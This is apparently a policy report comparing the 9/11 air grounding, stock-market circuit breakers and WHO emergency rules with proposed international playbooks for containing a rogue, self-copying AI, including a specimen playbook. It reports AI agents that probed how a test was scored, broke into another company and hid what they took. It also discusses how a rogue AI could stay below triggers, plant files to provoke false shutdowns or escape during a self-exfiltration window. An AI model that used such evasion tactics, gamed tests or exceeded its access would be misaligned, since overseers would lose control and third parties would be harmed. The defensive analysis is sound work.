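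Sliney could order every aircraft to land without knowing which ones had been hijacked. Half an hour after the first airliner hit the World Trade Center, the FAA told the military that it was still flying towards Washington, and a Delta flight that had not been hijacked was also under suspicion. Such mistakes mattered less once every aircraft had to land, because any that stayed in the air would stand out.

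The official plan for hijackings, by contrast, assumed that the pilot would report the hijacking, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. Controllers would tell their supervisors, who would pass the news up to FAA headquarters, and a coordinator there would ask the Pentagon for an escort aircraft. The defence secretary's office then had to approve the request.

This chain failed for United 93, the fourth hijacked flight. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and the Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. The Command Center raised the question with headquarters at 9:49 and was told that "everybody just left the room". United 93 crashed at 10:03. The 9/11 Commission found that headquarters never requested fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* adds that the FAA and the military's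 air defence command lacked effective means of communicating.

On the same morning, the FAA's operations staff made an enormous decision within minutes, while its executives failed to make a smaller one in 27 minutes. The staff directly controlled air traffic, and much of what they needed to do was routine, since they often stopped take-offs because of bad weather and controllers land aircraft all day. They improvised the decision to land every aircraft at once. But they did not use all their powers. Boston controllers had asked for a nationwide warning to pilots to secure their cockpits, and the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center sent one.

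The order also needed help from abroad. Hundreds of airliners were crossing the oceans towards the United States, and the FAA could turn them away but could not open Canadian runways to them. Canada let more than 220 flights land, carrying about 33,000 people, although any of them might have had hijackers on board. It also stopped most of its own departures. Gander, a town of about 10,000 in Newfoundland, received 38 airliners.

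Canadian and American controllers pass aircraft to each other every day, so Canada could agree quickly without a special treaty. Canada also had a strong reason to help, because aircraft with nowhere to land would run out of fuel. A foreign government asked to disconnect a data centre would have less reason to hurry, and its own citizens might depend on the data centre.

Nobody had decided beforehand how the grounding would end. Airlines started flying again on 13 September under new security rules. On 22 September President George W. Bush signed a law that gave them up to $5 billion, partly for losses from the grounding, and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

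### A halt that nobody has to order

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent. According to Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, a presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers, and the industry adopted them in 1988. Bloomberg's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020) lists the commission's report as the first to recommend them.

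The current thresholds apply to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If it falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. From 3:25 pm, 35 minutes before the market closes, only the 20 per cent threshold applies. Traders know the exact index levels before the market opens, and nobody has to judge on the day whether a fall is serious enough to stop trading. People's Pundit Daily (2020) gave the levels for 12 March 2020 as 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10.

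The United States has more than a dozen competing stock exchanges. If only one halted, sellers would move to the others, much as internet traffic moves around a carrier that drops a route. All the exchanges have therefore adopted the same rule, approved by their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When a stock index crosses a threshold, the exchanges where the shares are listed send a halt message over shared data feeds, and the others stop trading too. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* notes that the coordinated rules do not apply before the market opens or after it closes.

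The circuit breakers had halted trading on only one day before 2020, in October 1997. During the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, they halted it on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time at the 7 per cent threshold, according to Westlaw Journal's *2020 hindsight* (2020). The four halts totalled one hour over eight trading days. On the first three days, prices recovered slightly after the halt and then fell further.

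The SEC asked the exchanges to study these events. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breakers had worked as intended, though the exchanges were reviewing their own rule. Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices swung more just after each reopening, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest. It also found that some exchanges reopened noticeably later than others.

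### When traders run for the exit

A known threshold can encourage the selling it is supposed to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and a fund has to raise cash today. If the fund waits, a trading halt may stop it from selling, so it sells now and pushes the index closer to the 7 per cent threshold.

The evidence from the United States is mixed. MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model by Hui Chen and colleagues that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker generally lowers share prices, and prices become more volatile as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found the opposite behaviour in trading data from March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But three of the four halts came within minutes of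 the opening, so traders had little time to see a threshold approaching.

China's experience in 2016 fits the model better. From 4 January, a new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of opening, the second a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator withdrew the breaker that night and said that it had done more harm than good. With the thresholds only two percentage points apart, anyone who had not sold before the first halt had a good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, however, so the breaker may not have caused the whole rush to sell.

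### Declaring a health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which had 197 parties by the end of 2025, a government that hears of an urgent outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it has serious effects on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, or it carries a significant risk of leading to restrictions on travel or trade. A government could therefore take 72 hours to notify WHO and still meet both deadlines. If an AI's copies doubled every six hours, their number would grow 4,096-fold in that time.

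WHO can follow up reports from sources other than a country's government and ask that government to verify them. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

The director-general then decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The affected state can object, but after 48 hours without agreement the director-general can still declare an emergency, once an emergency committee of outside experts has given its advice. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines as "non-binding advice".

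#### COVID-19 in January 2020

The emergency committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted an emergency declared, as quoted in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Others thought it too early. In its statement, published by WHO (2020), the committee criticised the choice as "restrictive and binary" and asked for an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency anyway, as he did for mpox in 2022 when the committee was split, but he waited until 30 January 2020.

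China's count of confirmed cases rose from 557 on 23 January to 7,711 a week later, although some of the increase probably came from more testing. There were also 83 cases in 18 other countries, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020).

*COVID-19* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021), the review that WHO's member states had requested, judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. But the eight-day delay before the declaration did less damage than the weeks of inaction after it. Most governments took no strong action until March, because waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting on uncertain evidence. The panel called February "a lost month". Countries that had set up clear chains of command after the SARS epidemic of 2003 tended to do better.

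WHO could not stop governments from imposing travel restrictions either. The committee had advised against them, but the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. A state that disrupts international travel or trade for more than 24 hours must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can only ask it to reconsider.

#### The amendments of 2025

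WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments require each state to name an authority to coordinate its response. They also set up a committee of member states to help with implementation, but it cannot enforce compliance. A higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", was added too. An intermediate level, which the 2020 committee had wanted, would have been more useful in a week like that of 22 January, but governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert".

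The amendments bound every party that did not object by a deadline, without separate ratification, so they took effect about 15 months after adoption. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven needed their parliaments' approval and planned to withdraw their objections once they had it. The other four seem to have had political reasons, mostly fear for their sovereignty. The United States announced its decision in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

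### Why the domestic systems acted faster

The FAA and the American stock exchanges could act fast because everyone whose cooperation they needed was already under the same authority. Pilots in American airspace have to follow controllers' instructions, and an exchange that ignored a halt would have to answer to the SEC. WHO can notify and advise governments, but each government decides for itself how to respond.

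A measurable trigger helped the exchanges, but the FAA had none, so Sliney relied on judgement. He probably could not have written a useful rule on 10 September. The measures were also easy to reverse, since grounded aircraft can take off again and traders can place their orders 15 minutes later. The people in charge could therefore reasonably act on incomplete evidence.

The aviation and market systems also had intermediate steps. The FAA closed New York's airspace, then stopped take-offs, and finally ordered aircraft in flight to land, while the exchanges have three thresholds. WHO's committee could only choose whether or not to declare an emergency, and its statement suggests that this contributed to the delay.

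### What carries over to the internet

Letting lower-level staff act is probably the easiest feature to copy. A cloud company could authorise the engineer on duty to pause servers without first consulting an executive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged activity already works roughly like this.

Intermediate steps would suit cloud companies too. A company could first stop suspicious accounts from starting new servers. Like the ban on take-offs, this would prevent growth without interrupting what is already running. The company could then cut the accounts' internet access, and finally pause their servers. Pausing is about as reversible as a trading halt, since the company can save a virtual server's memory and resume the server later.

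How much harm a false alarm does determines how sensitive a trigger can be. Let e be the number of real emergencies per year and D the damage that an automatic response prevents in each. If false alarms occur f times a year and each costs H, the trigger is worthwhile when

eD > fH.

Suppose a real emergency comes once in 20 years and acting automatically prevents €1 billion of damage, an average of €50 million a year. If each false alarm causes a 15-minute pause that costs €1 million, the trigger is worthwhile with up to 50 false alarms a year. If each one instead causes a 24-hour shutdown, which costs €96 million at the same rate, even one a year is too many. A short pause is therefore a better automatic response than a long one, provided someone is ready to extend it when the emergency is real.

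Deciding what should set off the trigger is harder, because there is no index of rogue AI activity. Response teams might count the unconnected networks where the same files had been found, but an AI that knew the threshold could try to stay below it, or plant its files on healthy networks to get them shut down. It might also spread faster as the count neared the threshold, a version of the magnet effect. Keeping the threshold secret would make these tactics harder, but the companies that had to act on it would need to know it. China's experience is a reason to set thresholds well apart, and Sliney's is a reason to let a person act before any threshold is reached.

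Responders would also find it hard to tell when they had finished, because a copy of an AI can remain dormant on a forgotten server for months. The FAA, by contrast, could see on radar that the sky was empty, and no aircraft could stay up for more than a few hours.

The single authority is the hardest feature to copy. The three largest cloud companies are American, so the US government could require all three to follow one rule, as the SEC does with exchanges, at least where foreign law allows it. But each government regulates its own carriers and would have to adopt the rule separately. If 20 governments did so, they would be much more likely to all act in time, as in the earlier example of correlated responses, but one false alarm could disconnect systems in all 20 countries.

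Governments could adopt such a rule faster with WHO's method, which treats silence as consent. But governments can still opt out, as the 11 rejections show, and a refusal by the United States would leave much of the world's cloud computing outside the rule.

An international declaration would have more effect if national laws specified in advance what measures it would trigger. A carrier in Brazil could then start filtering traffic as soon as the declaration arrived, without waiting for its government to decide. But officials might hesitate longer to make a declaration if it automatically triggered disruptive measures. WHO's committee was divided even over a declaration that had no binding effect.

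Fear of financial losses can also delay the first report. A country that reports an outbreak risks travel bans, and the International Health Regulations provide no compensation for them. Similarly, if a cloud company reported a rogue AI on its servers, other networks might block its customers. Congress compensated airlines for the grounding only after it happened. Promising compensation in advance would give the cloud company less reason to keep quiet.

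## Proposals for pre-authorised international AI playbooks

Stock exchanges and the World Health Organization respond to emergencies under rules written in advance. A playbook for a rogue AI would similarly be a written plan that fixes triggers, contacts, measures and decision rights before an emergency. Researchers have published several proposals for AI playbooks since mid-2025. Most are plans for warning other governments or coordinating with them. Few would let anyone act without asking for permission again, although waiting for permission is one of the delays a playbook could remove.

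### When to raise the alarm

Somani and colleagues, the RAND researchers who found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents, and that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. The developer's staff would therefore act first, which suits an AI still on the developer's servers. The researchers call for better coordination between countries too, but they leave the thresholds for later and would give nobody power over servers abroad.

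Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose actual thresholds. They summarise an April 2026 paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, in which officials take an incident through eight criteria in turn:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules exclude it, for instance because it is military?
3. Did an AI help someone with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights (its parameters) leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of the model?
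4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Does containment take more than one country?
7. Would permanent damage in one country also harm others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, officials escalate the incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it. Any event in the third criterion triggers immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Escalating early makes sense for a rogue AI because there may be little time to intervene, and a developer who sees a model escape may not see what it does afterwards.

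*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests the criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five would be escalated, including a state's AI-assisted espionage campaign, two would trigger an alert, and three would get no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The only loss-of-control case, which involved an autonomous agent, would trigger an alert, and none of the ten involved an AI copying itself across borders. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the criteria would work in an internet-scale AI emergency.

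In the Hugging Face case, the third criterion would not have helped until OpenAI recognised its own agents, because the victim could not tell that a developer had lost control. Gomez and Harré's group make the more general point that a trigger fails if the people who have to apply it lack the data. The criteria also don't determine what governments may do after they escalate an incident.

### Agreements and powers prepared in advance

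*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only after a crisis, so governments should have agreements ready to adopt when one comes. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Countries reached agreement faster because an American-led draft on phasing down certain refrigerant gases had already existed for years.

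A draft prepared in advance shortens negotiations, but governments still have to adopt it, and an AI that doubles every few hours would keep spreading in the meantime. Such drafts would therefore probably help more in a second AI emergency than in the first.

The paper's proposal for national powers would help sooner. The powers would activate automatically under pre-defined conditions, and the government could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels. Courts and transparency rules would limit their use. Chatham House also wants companies to coordinate model shutdowns and patches when someone crosses an agreed "red line". It wants allied countries' AI safety institutes to form joint rapid-response teams. Each government would set its own trigger conditions, and an activation in one country would have no legal effect in another.

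Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, proposes a playbook for AI emergencies in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a December 2025 essay in TIME. He would place the international part under the United Nations. Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and is too much for any single country to handle. Suspected AI involvement would be enough to meet this definition, which is sensible because investigators can take a long time to identify the cause. The playbook would include a severity scale, a global coordinator, a shared reporting system and authenticated radio messages. Each country would name a contact point that answers at all hours.

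Truby assumes that technical plans for repairing servers and networks already exist, and that governments mainly lack a plan for preventing panic and keeping communication going. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises Truby's essay for treating panic as the real risk, when some breakdowns may have no ready fix. The criticism is partly fair, because Truby's examples of containment, slowing down high-risk AI services and switching infrastructure to manual control, wouldn't stop an AI copy that rents a server under a false name. Truby also doesn't settle who could order these measures.

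The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a second essay by Truby, which adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. It also considers who could negotiate with an escaped AI on humanity's behalf. A single channel would prevent governments from sending contradictory messages, but an attacker who blocked it could disrupt the whole response.

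### Plans that deal mostly with prevention

Chinese law divides the country's general emergency system into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) proposes adding rules for AI developers to this system. Each developer would publish the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safety measures it will take if a model has them. For example, if tests showed that a model could copy itself without help, the developer might have to tighten security or keep the model off the market. Regulators could make these policies a condition of registering a model.

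The trigger is therefore a test result, which usually comes well before any emergency, and the developer applies the measures to its own systems. Zhang and Kodama's group compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that developers suspend dangerous models and that cloud companies cut off the hardware a rogue AI needs. These measures are domestic, so they do not address how a Chinese official should handle a foreign government's request to disconnect a data centre.

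Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls its proposal a "Loss of Control Playbook", but it too is mainly about prevention. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend limiting where people deploy an AI, what tools it has and what it may do with them. An agent that books hospital appointments, for instance, doesn't need to rent servers, so the hospital should not give it a payment card. They mention emergency response plans only in a list of things governments should have, and advise that the plans be "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact".

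The proposal does help define an emergency. It grades loss of control by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt. The grades range from a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain, through a "bounded" loss that people can contain at great cost, to human extinction. A containment playbook would apply to the bounded cases. Without agreed grades like these, officials might raise the alarm over minor malfunctions so often that nobody would take the alarms seriously.

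### Which measures, and who approves them

Gruetzemacher goes furthest in matching measures to emergencies. He distinguishes accidents from adversaries, in addition to the grades of disruption described earlier. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers would slow or disconnect the systems and allow a quick restart. Against an AI that resists control, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each approved at a higher level, and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Shutting down power or industrial production would need the highest political approval.

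Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could build circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, because power grids and stock markets already have them. Preparing the severe steps is harder because it needs authority at the level of national security. He names international shutdowns and agreed protocols for disconnecting infrastructure across borders, but does not work out who would start them. His framework does not cover detection, verification or geopolitics.

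Responders may also struggle to tell accidents from adversaries in time. OpenAI's agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, which sounds like an accident, but they broke into another company and hid what they took. Responders could begin with easily reversible measures and keep them in place if the AI tries to get around them.

Authority granted in advance would probably be most valuable during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". This is the period just after a capable AI escapes, when it has not yet built up backup copies and so still depends on computers that investigators can identify.

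A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let rival states delegate emergency power. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern by unanimity, but the director-general of its technical body could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to thirty days. This power covers rules on chips and AI training, not disconnecting a rogue AI. A similar time limit might still make delegated shutdown powers more acceptable.

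### How far each proposal goes

| Proposal | Trigger | Notifying | Coordinating | Authorising action in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Still to be agreed | Developers report to governments | Across sectors and countries | No |
| Gomez and Machado | Eight criteria | Yes | Identifies when countries need to coordinate | No |
| Chatham House | Red lines and national conditions, still to be written | Yes | Draft agreements, back channels and expert teams | Yes, within each country |
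| Truby | Risk of severe cross-border harm beyond one country's capacity | Yes | A global coordinator under the UN | Lists measures, but not who may order them |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model's test results | Developers report to regulators | Mainly within China | Only the developer's own safety measures |
| Gruetzemacher | Type and severity of the incident | Outside the framework | Joint shutdowns, without a procedure | Automatic measures for accidents; approval at each step against an adversary |
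| Stix and colleagues | None for emergencies | Not developed | Not developed | No |

Only the Chatham House and Gruetzemacher proposals would clearly let anyone impose emergency measures on others without new approval, and both leave the international part unfinished. None of these proposals would allow a carrier in Brazil to start filtering traffic because response teams in Singapore and Germany had confirmed an emergency.

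### A specimen playbook entry

The following entry illustrates what such an authorisation could look like. No government or company has adopted it, and the numbers are only reasonable starting points.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI is copying itself onto servers that belong to several companies |
| Trigger | Three unconnected organisations in at least two countries find the same unauthorised AI, identified by matching files or stolen credentials, and investigators have seen it copy itself. Alternatively, a developer reports a copy of its model running outside its control |
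| Confirmation | Within one hour, two of three sources confirm the emergency: a response team in an affected country, a response team in a second country, and a laboratory that has examined a captured copy. Each must check the evidence itself |
| Contacts | Each government names a duty officer and a deputy, and each company an engineer who can act alone. All keep the list on paper and make test calls every month |
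| Order | Duty officers in two countries sign it. It lists every account and address and has a serial number and an end time |
| Cloud companies may | Pause the listed accounts and servers, save their disks and memory offline, and stop the accounts from renting more |
| Carriers may | Drop traffic to and from the listed single addresses, but not whole address ranges or domain names |
| Expiry | After 24 hours, unless one source confirms again. If communications fail, the measures continue for one more day. After seven days, only ordinary national law applies |
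| Legal protection | Companies that follow the order in good faith are not liable in participating countries. A public fund compensates people wrongly disconnected |
| Review | Affected customers can object at any time and get an answer within four hours. A court can end the order. An independent panel publishes its findings within 30 days |
| If the trigger does not fit | Duty officers in two countries can together order a pause of up to two hours |

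The confirmation rule asks for two of three sources because a rule that needs every source to agree would miss more real emergencies. If each source confirms with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three do is

3p² − 2p³.

Suppose each source confirms 90 per cent of real emergencies within the hour and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. The last column is based on 20 false alarms a year.

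| Rule | Real emergencies confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Mistaken activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source is enough | 90% | 5% | One a year |
| Two sources, both must confirm | 81% | 0.25% | One in 20 years |
| Two of three sources | 97% | 0.7% | One in about seven years |

These figures hold only if each source examines the evidence separately. If confirmation takes an hour and the companies need another hour to act, an AI that doubles every six hours would grow by 26 per cent in the meantime, which is tolerable. But those two hours begin only after somebody has matched the evidence, which took nine days in the Hugging Face case.

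Expiry is the hardest part to get right because it conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures against an adversary in place until the threat is gone. He also wants circuit breakers to leave systems disconnected if someone tampers with the mechanism. But a mistaken order that never expired could keep a business offline indefinitely. The extra day after a communications failure is a compromise. An AI that blocked the confirmation would gain nothing at first, and one that had forged the order could prolong it by only a day.

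### Objections

Any written trigger can miss an event that its drafters did not foresee. Gomez and Harré's group found this problem in existing laws. Many reporting duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after someone has suffered harm, and officials generally assess incidents one at a time. Some conditions, such as an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, are also too vague to check quickly. The EU's rules for banks are more practical because they set several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours, and count incidents with the same cause together.

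A rogue AI could also read the trigger and stay below it. In the specimen entry, it might confine itself to two organisations at a time. It would then spread much more slowly, so the trigger would do some good even if the AI avoided it. An AI that left no traces that could be matched would be more dangerous, because it could spread quickly without setting off the trigger. The two-hour pause is for cases like this, in which experienced people see a pattern that the rule doesn't cover.

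Some kinds of attack happen all the time, so a trigger that reacted to each one would never switch off. Gomez and Harré's group recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate of attacks, as banks do with fraud. Response teams could do the same with automated break-ins once they agreed on what to count.

Publishing a playbook would help an adversary prepare. Truby's second essay warns that a superintelligent AI would probably have absorbed much of what humans know and anticipated their responses. Governments could keep contact details, passwords and lists of known addresses secret and publish only the decision rights and limits, which companies and courts have to know anyway. It would be safer to assume that the AI also knows the secret parts and to choose measures that would still work. A cloud company can pause a server even if the AI running on it expects this, though a forewarned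 AI might spread to more providers first.

Gruetzemacher sees an advantage in openness, because an AI weighing whether to seize control would be less certain of success if people were visibly ready to contain it. This could deter an AI that plans carefully and can wait, but it would not deter a crude program that copies itself whenever it can.

The strongest reason for caution about shutdown powers is that governments could use them for censorship. A government that controls its own carriers can already censor at home, but a playbook might let it censor through foreign companies too. Shutdown powers could also do a lot of damage if used by mistake. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world.

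The specimen entry reduces that danger by requiring confirmation and a signature from a second country, and by barring domain names and whole address ranges. Two friendly governments could still confirm each other's lies. Requiring an independent laboratory to confirm as well would make this harder, but one slow laboratory could then hold up every order. Participating countries would have to choose between these risks, and could reasonably exclude governments that routinely shut down the internet for political reasons.

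Many states will not bind themselves. Chatham House thinks binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are decades away at best. Voluntary promises are also unreliable. By December 2025, eight of the 20 companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to Zhang and Kodama's group. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

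The specimen entry would require less of governments than a treaty that gives an international body power over their networks. Each government would order only the companies under its own jurisdiction to act, and would agree beforehand to do so once the trigger and confirmations were in place. A few countries could start without the rest. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, recommends starting an international AI agency in a similar way, with a coalition of willing states, companies and scientific institutions. If China stayed out of such a coalition, it might still receive warnings through its incident channel with the United States, but the playbook would not cover a large number of servers.

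A plan that nobody has practised may also fail for trivial reasons, such as a wrong telephone number. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, notes that many organisations have tested their plans for ordinary cyberattacks in exercises and real incidents, but that few have updated them for AI. Participants could test the specimen entry cheaply by placing a harmless program on a rented server, reporting it without warning and measuring how long each company takes to pause it. Monthly tests would show which contacts had stopped answering, but not how well the system would handle a hundred real orders at once.

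### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

China has probably gone furthest in writing official plans for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and recommend steps from preparation to recovery, but they do not set up a procedure for responding with other countries. Zhang and Kodama's group write that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

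In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices run from preparation to reporting, but they are voluntary. The severity scale in the unfinished update of the US national cyber plan runs from "white" to "black", the colour for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). An AI that was quietly copying itself might rate no higher than "yellow", the colour for an incident that could have wider consequences.

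In November 2026, California and members of Congress put forward three proposals for binding emergency shutdown powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the triggers were undefined, the controls were untested, and none of the proposals had become law by 23 November. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but this reporting duty does not provide a shutdown power.

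The UN appears to have no procedure for declaring or managing an AI emergency. Its contact directory, like the EU's Cyber Blueprint, covers cyber incidents generally. In March 2026 Chatham House was still suggesting that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents.

The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on shared ways to measure and evaluate AI. Chatham House wants governments to give the institutes formal roles in crisis response, which implies that they had none in early 2026.

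OpenAI's 30-minute limit applies only to its own systems, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only information sharing. The published results of CISA's and RAND's exercises do not include how long a foreign carrier or cloud company took to carry out an order to contain an AI.
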